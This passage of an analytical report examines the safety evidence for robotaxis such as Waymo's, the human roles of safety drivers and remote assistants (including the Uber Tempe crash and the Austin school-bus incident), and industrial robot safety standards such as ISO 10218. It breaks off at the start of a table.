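The arithmetic that makes a numerical target impractical for small British fleets also applies to Waymo. If a fleet drives n miles with no deaths, the upper 95% bound on its death rate is about 3/n deaths per mile. For Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for all US driving, in the same units, was 1.2 in 2024 and 1.06 in the first half of 2025. Even if Waymo had no deaths, it could not yet show on this evidence that its cars kill fewer people than average drivers do.

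Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes up to June. The Los Angeles Times describes a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that killed one person and a crash in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. Counting both crashes raises the upper bound on its fatal crash rate to about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate.

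Pedestrian deaths are rarer, so their rate takes longer to measure. Drivers in the United States killed about 7,500 pedestrians in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles, or one every 430 million miles. An average driver covering Waymo's distance would probably not have killed a pedestrian. Neither of the two fatal crashes killed a pedestrian, so the 3/n bound applies. It gives 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate for pedestrians. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Waymo added 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need another five years. City streets probably have more pedestrian deaths per mile than the country as a whole, so a comparison with city drivers would take less time. If crashes are included regardless of fault, the Dallas crash has already ended the run of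 miles without a pedestrian death.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. It reports 95% fewer of these crashes than expected, about three instead of 58. This is strong evidence about severe crashes in general, but Waymo does not give a separate figure for pedestrians.

### What a good average leaves out

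The calculations above assume that crashes are independent, as they mostly are among human drivers. But thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so a bad update could give them all the same fault on the same day. Waymo pools its miles across software versions because each version alone would have too few. The average therefore describes past versions better than the one now on the road.

Many failures never enter the crash data because nobody gets hurt. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* describes a car that drove through moving traffic against a red light. Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's lane. Police in Austin have reported robotaxis ignoring officers' hand signals and driving around barricades, and the city's schools have filmed them passing stopped buses. A fleet could repeat such violations hundreds of times and keep an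 excellent injury rate, even though the same violations could injure a child who stepped out at the wrong moment.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 96% for collisions at intersections but 48% for rear-end collisions, so people in the cars in front and behind benefit less than people in crossing traffic. The seven pedestrian crashes are far too few to compare children with adults or night with day. Comparing children with adults would be useful because research detectors have missed children more often. Publishing near misses by age group and lighting would help, since near misses are more common than injuries.

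The total number of injuries also depends on whether robotaxis replace human driving. Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so they reduce the total if more than 18% of their miles replace miles that people would have driven. For pedestrian injuries, the threshold is about 8%. Robotaxis probably exceed both thresholds easily, though a service that mainly drew passengers from buses and trains might not. Waymo argues instead that its service would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which is the wrong calculation.

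### The cost of delay

Developers reply that waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive over four million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. It also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept human drivers' safety record.

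This is a strong argument against demanding perfection or suspending Waymo's whole service over a single crash. By Waymo's figures, a month's suspension would lead to about four more serious-injury crashes if human drivers took over the trips. The argument is much weaker against restrictions aimed at a particular failure. For example, keeping the cars off freeways would not give up any safety benefit measured so far, because the comparisons cover only surface streets. Other companies also cannot use Waymo's results to justify their own expansion. Until they publish their mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether delaying them would increase or reduce deaths.

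## What safety drivers and remote assistants can and cannot catch

Waymo's crash record covers miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, though the cars could signal remote assistants for help. Other companies still put a trained person in the driver's seat, and some carmakers sell systems that rely on the owner to take over. News reports often call all of these people "operators", although they differ in what they can see, what they can do and which mistakes they are responsible for.

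### Four human roles

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and watches both the road and the automated driving system (ADS). They can't count on an alarm, so they have to notice the system's mistakes themselves, in time to correct them. At Level 3, a fallback user may look away until the ADS asks them to take over. A remote assistant, who may be in another country, gives the car advice while it continues to drive itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a video link.

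| Role | What the person sees | What the person may do | What the person usually answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road, continuously | Take over at any moment | Noticing the system's errors and driving safely |
| Fallback user | Anything, until the ADS asks | Take over on request | Responding to the request |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and data from the car | Advise the ADS | Giving correct advice, mainly to their employer |
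| Remote driver | A slightly delayed video picture | Steer, brake and accelerate | The driving, much as if they were in the car |

The last column varies by country. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but they must still respond when the car signals them to take over.

Remote assistance and remote driving can overlap. Waymo said in 2024 that its assistants see live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path. This is assistance rather than driving because the ADS decides whether and how to carry out the advice. However, Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that one American team at the company could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla goes further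 and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, which makes them remote drivers while they do so.

### Where the law requires a person

Under the UN regulations of 2026, an ADS feature is either ADSF-1, which can hand control to a fallback user, or ADSF-2, which must operate without one. The manufacturer therefore decides whether the vehicle needs a fallback user when it chooses which type to build.

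Under guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026, an ADSF-1 feature may respond to a police officer directing traffic by handing control to the fallback user. The manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, the regulations set no standard for remote intervention, and the UN working group has left that for future work.

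Under California's rules of 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Since 2018 the state has required safety drivers to have three years' driving experience and no drink-driving record for the past ten years.

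The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the rules for remote staff that apply once the driver's seat is empty. Companies must tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, and must train and certify them. An assistant must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. Remote drivers need the same abilities, and the company must also tell the DMV which driving tasks it may give them and under what circumstances.

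A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. California sets no limit for remote robotaxi drivers, although a taxi driver there must take a six-hour break after 12 hours at the wheel. Remote staff of both kinds need a driving licence, and the DMV accepts foreign ones. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the vehicle is doing.

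The same rules end one public source of evidence about human help. Companies used to report each "disengagement" in testing, including any time the safety driver had to take over for safety. They now report takeovers that follow a system failure, and vehicles that block a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them. They may no longer have to report a takeover in which the software misjudged a cyclist but no part had failed. A driverless car that stops, gets an answer from a remote assistant and drives on appears in neither set of reports.

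Germany requires a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch them continuously. The supervisor must decide whether to approve the manoeuvres a stuck car proposes, deactivate the car when it signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. The 2022 decree, as first issued, required supervisors to have a technical qualification, for example in mechanical or electrical engineering. The owner's insurance must cover the supervisor's liability. The remote role has clearer duties under these rules than in most places, but a qualified engineer can still misread a camera image.

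### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory study published in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better in the hour after that.

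A safety driver waits much longer for something to happen. If an ADS makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and averages 25 mph, its safety driver will see one about every 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks of driving. The job gets harder as the software improves, because the wait between mistakes gets longer.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this kind of problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody could work out how to automate. They also ask a person to check the machine's decisions, even though they installed it because it decides better than a person. Operators' skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded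 that the most successful automatic systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

More recent experiments found similar problems in cars. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton reported in 2018 that people who monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road doesn't guarantee that they will intervene. In a 2018 study, Trent Victor and colleagues asked 76 people to supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a bag, and did nothing to avoid it. The researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking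 straight at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

The people in these studies were not professional safety drivers, who have training and may do better. A company can shorten shifts, put two people in each car and film the driver's face. A camera will catch somebody looking at a phone, but not somebody who is looking at the road and trusts the car too much.

### How long taking over takes

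A fallback user is allowed to look away, so they have to work out what is happening as well as take the wheel. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator, who were busy with an on-screen task, either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally less well, checking their mirrors less and braking more.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. Their 26 drivers were travelling at 70 mph in a simulator when the car signalled them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 800 metres.

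Urgency would have shortened some of those times. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that people take over faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a device. But the range matters more than the median, because a manufacturer can't choose which owner will be in the seat. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a normal takeover request before it begins to stop. The slowest driver in the 2017 study would have missed that deadline by a wide margin, so the car has to be able to stop safely without the fallback user.

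The guidance for the new UN regulations addresses some of this. The European Commission proposed that makers test an ADS on people whose skills reflect those of its likely users, not only on engineers. Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance on the rule about where the user is looking. They list the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments as separate zones, and note that looking at one zone may be enough in some situations but not others. Checking where users look is better than checking that their eyes are open, but the drivers who crashed on the test track would have passed this check.

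### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
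|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed that it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Predicted that it would stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, moving into the car's path | Found that it could no longer steer round, and held back the brakes |
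| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected her. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 38 metres to stop from that speed. At a steady 44 mph, it covers that distance in 1.9 seconds. The sensors had therefore detected her more than three seconds before the car had to start reacting to stop in time.

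Uber had also disabled or delayed the braking that might have compensated. It switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they programmed the ADS to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard. The safety driver could act during that second, but the car did not alert her until it was over. If the car could no longer avoid a collision by then, it only slowed gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. With full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, the formula gives an impact speed of about 17 mph, though real brakes take a moment to build up pressure.

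Emergency braking therefore depended on Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television talent show, and the NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display. The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

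The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one. Cameras inside the cars recorded the safety drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

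Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, had already used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. By absorbing the blame, that person protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of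 both concentrated on the operators' and pilots' errors and gave less attention to the design of the controls and automation.

This description fits the Tempe crash only partly, because Vasquez had more control than the phrase suggests. She could have braked at any time, and her job was to watch the road. Excusing her completely would also have given other safety drivers less reason to pay attention. But her inattention was predictable, since 70 years of research had shown that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Uber designed a system in which one person's lapse could be fatal, then removed the colleague who might have noticed it, yet only Vasquez was convicted.

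Prosecuting safety drivers may deter some of them from using their phones, but it can't keep a bored person alert for 400 hours. A company can add a second safety driver, have somebody check the camera footage, or leave emergency braking switched on. The company should therefore have the duty to take such measures, whether or not the driver is prosecuted.

### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant doesn't have to watch a single screen for hours while little happens, because the car sends a request when it needs help. But the car can't always detect whether the assistant's answer is wrong.

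On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The bus was stopped in daylight and clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane, and a fourth passed after the Waymo sent its question but before the assistant answered "No", according to the NTSB. The car behind the Waymo followed it past the bus.

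The board has not explained why the assistant got it wrong. Traffic flowing past the bus may have made it look as though the signals were off, or the assistant may have answered in a hurry or had a poor picture, but these are guesses.

An assistant's answer should count for less when the car already has good evidence the other way. Suppose the ADS puts the probability that the signals are active at p, and assistants answer such questions wrongly with probability e. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

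$$\frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

If assistants are wrong once in 100 answers and the car initially estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active, a "No" reduces that chance to 1%. If the initial estimate is 95%, the same "No" leaves a 16% chance, and a second "No" from somebody who judged independently would reduce that to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, and nobody outside Waymo knows the car's actual estimate. A wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be about to cross, which is much worse than the minute or two of waiting caused by a wrong "Yes", so it would be reasonable to require more evidence before moving than before staying put.

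### A recall for a different fault

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, but for a fault in the ADS itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly calculated that they were blocking it. In rulebook terms, the rule against obstructing a bus had overridden the rule to stay stopped for it.

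On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus and then drove round the front of it, close to students who were getting off (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). The incident prompted the first federal investigation of this kind of manoeuvre.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company decided to file a recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

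Austin's school district recorded another violation after the fix, its twentieth of the school year, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January and that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since the previous May. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused because it thought its software fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

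Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and handled them better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The human total covers a whole city's traffic, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often those drivers met a stopped bus. Waymo could settle the argument by publishing its own number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

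Koopman also points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Either would have been a modest demand on a company whose earlier fix had failed, since school buses run for only a few hours a day on routes known in advance.

NHTSA's check on this recall, which it opened on 6 November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives the same number for the vehicles that Waymo updated, although the recall filing says 3,067. NHTSA will assess the software update and look for the causes of the incidents that followed it. Finding the causes may prove more useful than assessing the update, because if wrong answers from remote assistants caused some of the incidents, the update could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing them. News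 reports of 20 November mentioned no outcome.

### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the answers. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, and Waymo said better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile.

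The companies were more open about delays in communication, though not uniformly so.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
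| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the survey uses overseas staff. The few Motional assistants without a US licence all have a physical disability that prevents them from getting one. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it checks its assistants' driving history and criminal record, and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition.

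The wrong answer in Austin was an error of judgement or perception, and moving every remote assistance job to the United States would not prevent another. Markey's office suggests that a missing US licence or a slow connection might explain it, but neither is likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the licensing gap that the senator found concerned Waymo's overseas staff. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds makes almost no difference when the car is standing still and children are still boarding the bus.

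Delay matters much more for remote driving. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit, a car covers 4.5 metres a second. If the video arrives a quarter of a second late, the driver takes one second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car, the car travels 6.7 metres before it starts to brake and about 8 metres before it stops. A driver inside the car with the same reaction time would stop in about 6 metres. The extra distance of roughly 2 metres is tolerable in an empty street but not next to a crowd. Tesla did not give Markey's office an average or worst-case figure for its delay.

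Several companies said that a car that loses contact with its assistant will bring itself to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. All seven also said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo said its ADS can reject suggestions. This is believable when the car can check the advice. If an assistant proposes a path through a parked van, the sensors will detect the van. But the Austin car requested help because it couldn't resolve the question itself, so it had no certain answer to check the reply against.

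Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. He also announced a bill that would set standards for the staff's location, qualifications and delays, and require companies to report on their use of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)). The reporting requirement is probably the most valuable part, because nobody can judge the other standards without knowing how often the cars need help and how often the help is wrong.

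### Whether 70 people can help 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. That is one assistant for every 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required roughly one for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 assistants.

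Whether 70 is enough depends on the figure that the companies withheld. If N vehicles each make r requests an hour and each request takes m minutes, the average number of busy assistants is

$$\frac{N \times r \times m}{60}$$

The table applies this to 3,000 cars, all on the road at once. The request rates and times are invented.

| Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | Assistants busy on average | Share of 70 |
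|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 71% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 65 | 93% |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 143% |

The workload in the last row can't be sustained, because the queue would grow every minute. In the third row, assistants could keep up on average, but about four cars in ten would have to wait because requests don't arrive evenly. In the second row, fewer than one in 200 would wait. These estimates come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that any free assistant can take any request. A company therefore needs considerable spare capacity. Some of the 70 also belong to the team that handles collisions and speaks to the police, so they aren't always free for ordinary questions.

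The calculation also supports part of Waymo's case. Seventy people can supply at most 70 hours of help in an hour, or 1.4 minutes for each of 3,000 cars. If the whole fleet is out, the cars must operate without human attention about 98% of the time, which rules out some critics' suspicion that they are really remote-controlled taxis. But the calculation only limits how long the help lasts. It doesn't show how much safety depends on that help, since a wrong answer like the one the assistant gave in Austin takes only a moment.

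Small error rates also add up. If 3,000 cars each drove 12 hours a day and sent one request an hour, remote assistants would answer 36,000 requests a day. If they got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give 36 wrong answers a day, most of them harmless.

The assumption that cars need help independently of one another fails when one event affects many cars at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. If 1,000 cars asked for help in the same minute and each request took two minutes, 70 assistants would need almost half an hour to work through them, and the last cars in the queue might spend that time stopped in traffic lanes. Hiring enough assistants for such a peak would leave most of them idle on an ordinary day. It would be cheaper to design cars that can get out of traffic without help, and regulators could test this ability by cutting off remote assistance to part of a fleet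 during an approval trial.

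## How factory robots are separated from people and who may restart them

A factory robot that stops behind a fence is usually not a hazard, unlike a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane. The risk rises when somebody goes in to find out why the robot stopped, and again when somebody restarts it. Most rules for fenced robots therefore cover entry, what the robot may do while a person is inside, and restarting. Nobody has to watch the robot during normal production.

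### The robot and the cell

In February 2025, ISO published the first full revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The work took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1, which is mainly for robot manufacturers, treats the arm and its controls as an incomplete machine because many of the hazards depend on what a factory later does with the robot.

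Part 2 covers the application (the arm with its tool, workpieces and program) and the cell around it. Specialist firms called integrators build most cells, but a factory that assembles its own must meet the same requirements. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) warns that many such factories don't realise this. She led the ISO working group and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. Most of the group's 160 members also came from industry.

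Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts weighing 10 kg or less, cannot move its tool faster than 250 mm per second and cannot press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. It must meet all three limits by construction, so a powerful arm that software holds to 250 mm per second is still Class II, like most industrial robots. Ferraro, Freda and Pera note in *New standards for industrial robots* (2025) that 50 newtons is below the force at which volunteers in a German study began to feel pain, on every part of the body tested. The class describes the arm without its tool, so a Class I arm can still burn someone if an integrator fits it with a welding torch.

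### Explicit safety functions

A safety function is something the control system must do to protect people, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few. The new edition requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea, who says careful readers could have inferred many of the new requirements from the old text.

Each function has a required performance level, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable), which corresponds to a permitted rate of dangerous failures. The table combines some default levels from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, with the rates in ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety controls.

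| Safety function | Required result | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions stop | c | 1 to 3 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions linked to a safeguard stop | d | 0.1 to 1 |
| Enabling function | A protective stop follows when the person releases the switch | d | 0.1 to 1 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm per second | d | 0.1 to 1 |

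The emergency stop has the lowest level here because it is a backup that somebody has to press, whereas a worker relies on the protective stop every time they open the gate. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment, which also requires more documentation. Class I robots usually need only level b, which allows 3 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours.

The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. Engineers now often set a robot's speed and movement limits in software, so an intruder on the factory network could remove these protections. Integrators must cover cybersecurity and remote interventions in the handbook they supply with the cell. The standard doesn't cover theft of production data unless the theft could lead to injury.

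### When the standard binds anyone

The American edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The trade body A3 released its first two parts, which adopt the ISO text, in September 2025. A third part, for companies that use robot cells, followed in January 2026. American and Canadian experts wrote it because ISO's standards do not set requirements for users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026). Like the edition they replace, all three parts are voluntary, though OSHA can judge an employer by them.

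In Europe, the Machinery Directive is the binding law, and following the standard is one voluntary way to comply with it. On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal. A builder who follows them now has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A builder who departs from the standard must show compliance another way. But BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, warns that compliance with the standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

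This listing will be useful for only four and a half months, because the new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. In October 2026 the Commission was still preparing the first list of standards under the regulation. In *New Machinery Regulation*, IBF Solutions expects the list before the end of the year, with restrictions on older standards that do not cover a new requirement.

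Access to the standard is another problem. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for Part 2, which has grown from 72 pages to 223. The price is a minor expense for a large integrator but might be a significant one for a worker who wants to check whether a gate meets the standard.

### From the gate to the restart

Before designing a cell where a Class II arm lifts hot castings out of a press, for example, the integrator lists every task that people will do there, including cleaning, clearing jams and repairs. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how badly it could hurt someone, how often people would be exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Engineers then remove the hazards they can, put safeguards around the rest and rely on instructions only for any risk that remains.

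In this example, a fence with one gate surrounds the robot arm. The fence must be high enough that nobody can reach over it into the arm's path, and the gate must be far enough away that the arm stops before anyone walking in can reach it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop after the gate opens, a person could walk about 1.3 metres in that time, so the gate must be at least that far from the nearest point the arm can reach. The cell can be smaller if a lock holds the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

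When a worker opens the gate, its interlock signals the safety controller, a computer separate from the program that moves the arm. The controller triggers a protective stop. It can cut the motor power immediately or use the motors to slow the arm first, which is gentler on the machine and less likely to throw the casting. For some tasks, the controller may leave the power on while it checks that the arm remains still, and cut the power if the arm moves. This is called monitored standstill.

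Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because the worker may still be inside when a colleague or a draught shuts it. Someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, where they can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach the button. The reset only allows a restart, and the robot doesn't move until it receives a separate start command. In a large cell with blind corners, the person at the button can't see everyone, so engineers may add floor scanners or give each worker a key that they must carry inside. The controller will not accept a reset until every key is back in place.

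### One failed part should not disable the stop

Safety parts can also fail: a relay's contacts, for example, can weld together, so that it keeps supplying power after the gate opens. If the cell has only one relay, the arm keeps moving. Engineers therefore often put two in series, so that either can cut the power, and fit two contacts in the gate switch. Each time the gate opens, the controller checks that both relays and both contacts have responded. If one has not, the robot still stops, but the controller blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. Without this check, a failed relay could go unnoticed for years, leaving only the other to stop the robot.

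Suppose each relay fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, and the controller checks both every day. If the failures are independent, the chance of both relays failing on the same day is about one in 120 million, or once in 330,000 years. Real cells are less safe than this because some failures affect both relays at once, perhaps after a power surge or because the relays came from a bad batch. If 2% of failures are of this kind, the cell loses its stop about once in 1,500 years. Shared causes therefore matter far more than coincidence, and a third relay from the same batch would add little protection. Using different types of relay and running their cables along separate routes would help more.

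The 2011 edition required this kind of tolerance to a single fault for most robot safety functions. The new Part 1 also accepts a single channel that the system tests regularly, provided dangerous failures occur less than about 0.44 times per million hours. A weak part can also limit the whole function, according to Ferraro and colleagues. If a stop depends on a Class I robot at level b and a gripper at level c, and the exact failure rates are unknown, an integrator can claim no more than level b for the combination. To reach level d, the integrator has to improve the robot's part of the function or add an external one.

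### What a person may do inside

Any worker can press an emergency stop without permission. The button is a poor safeguard for someone entering the cell, because a colleague can reset it. Workers also use emergency stops to shut the robot down at the end of a shift, which can make it drop what it is holding. The new standard requires a separate "normal stop" that holds the load safely, partly to discourage this use of the emergency stop.

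A technician sometimes has to work beside a powered robot. To teach it a new path, they may need to move the tool to within a millimetre of a workpiece, which is difficult to judge from behind a fence. They switch the robot out of automatic mode with a selector that locks in each position, usually with a key. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two manual modes, reduced speed and high speed, and gives access codes as an alternative to the key.

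At reduced speed, the tool may move no faster than 250 mm per second. If the technician takes half a second to react, the tool travels at most 125 mm in that time, compared with a metre at 2 metres per second. The lower speed gives the technician time to step back, but even a slow Class II arm can crush somebody against a press.

For this reason the technician also holds an enabling switch, usually on the handheld control called a teach pendant. The switch has three positions, and the robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle one. A frightened person may drop the pendant or clench it, so the arm stops if the technician either lets go or squeezes hard. After a hard squeeze, the technician must release the switch completely before enabling movement again. While the technician has control, nobody else can start the robot from another panel.

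| Task | State of the robot | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
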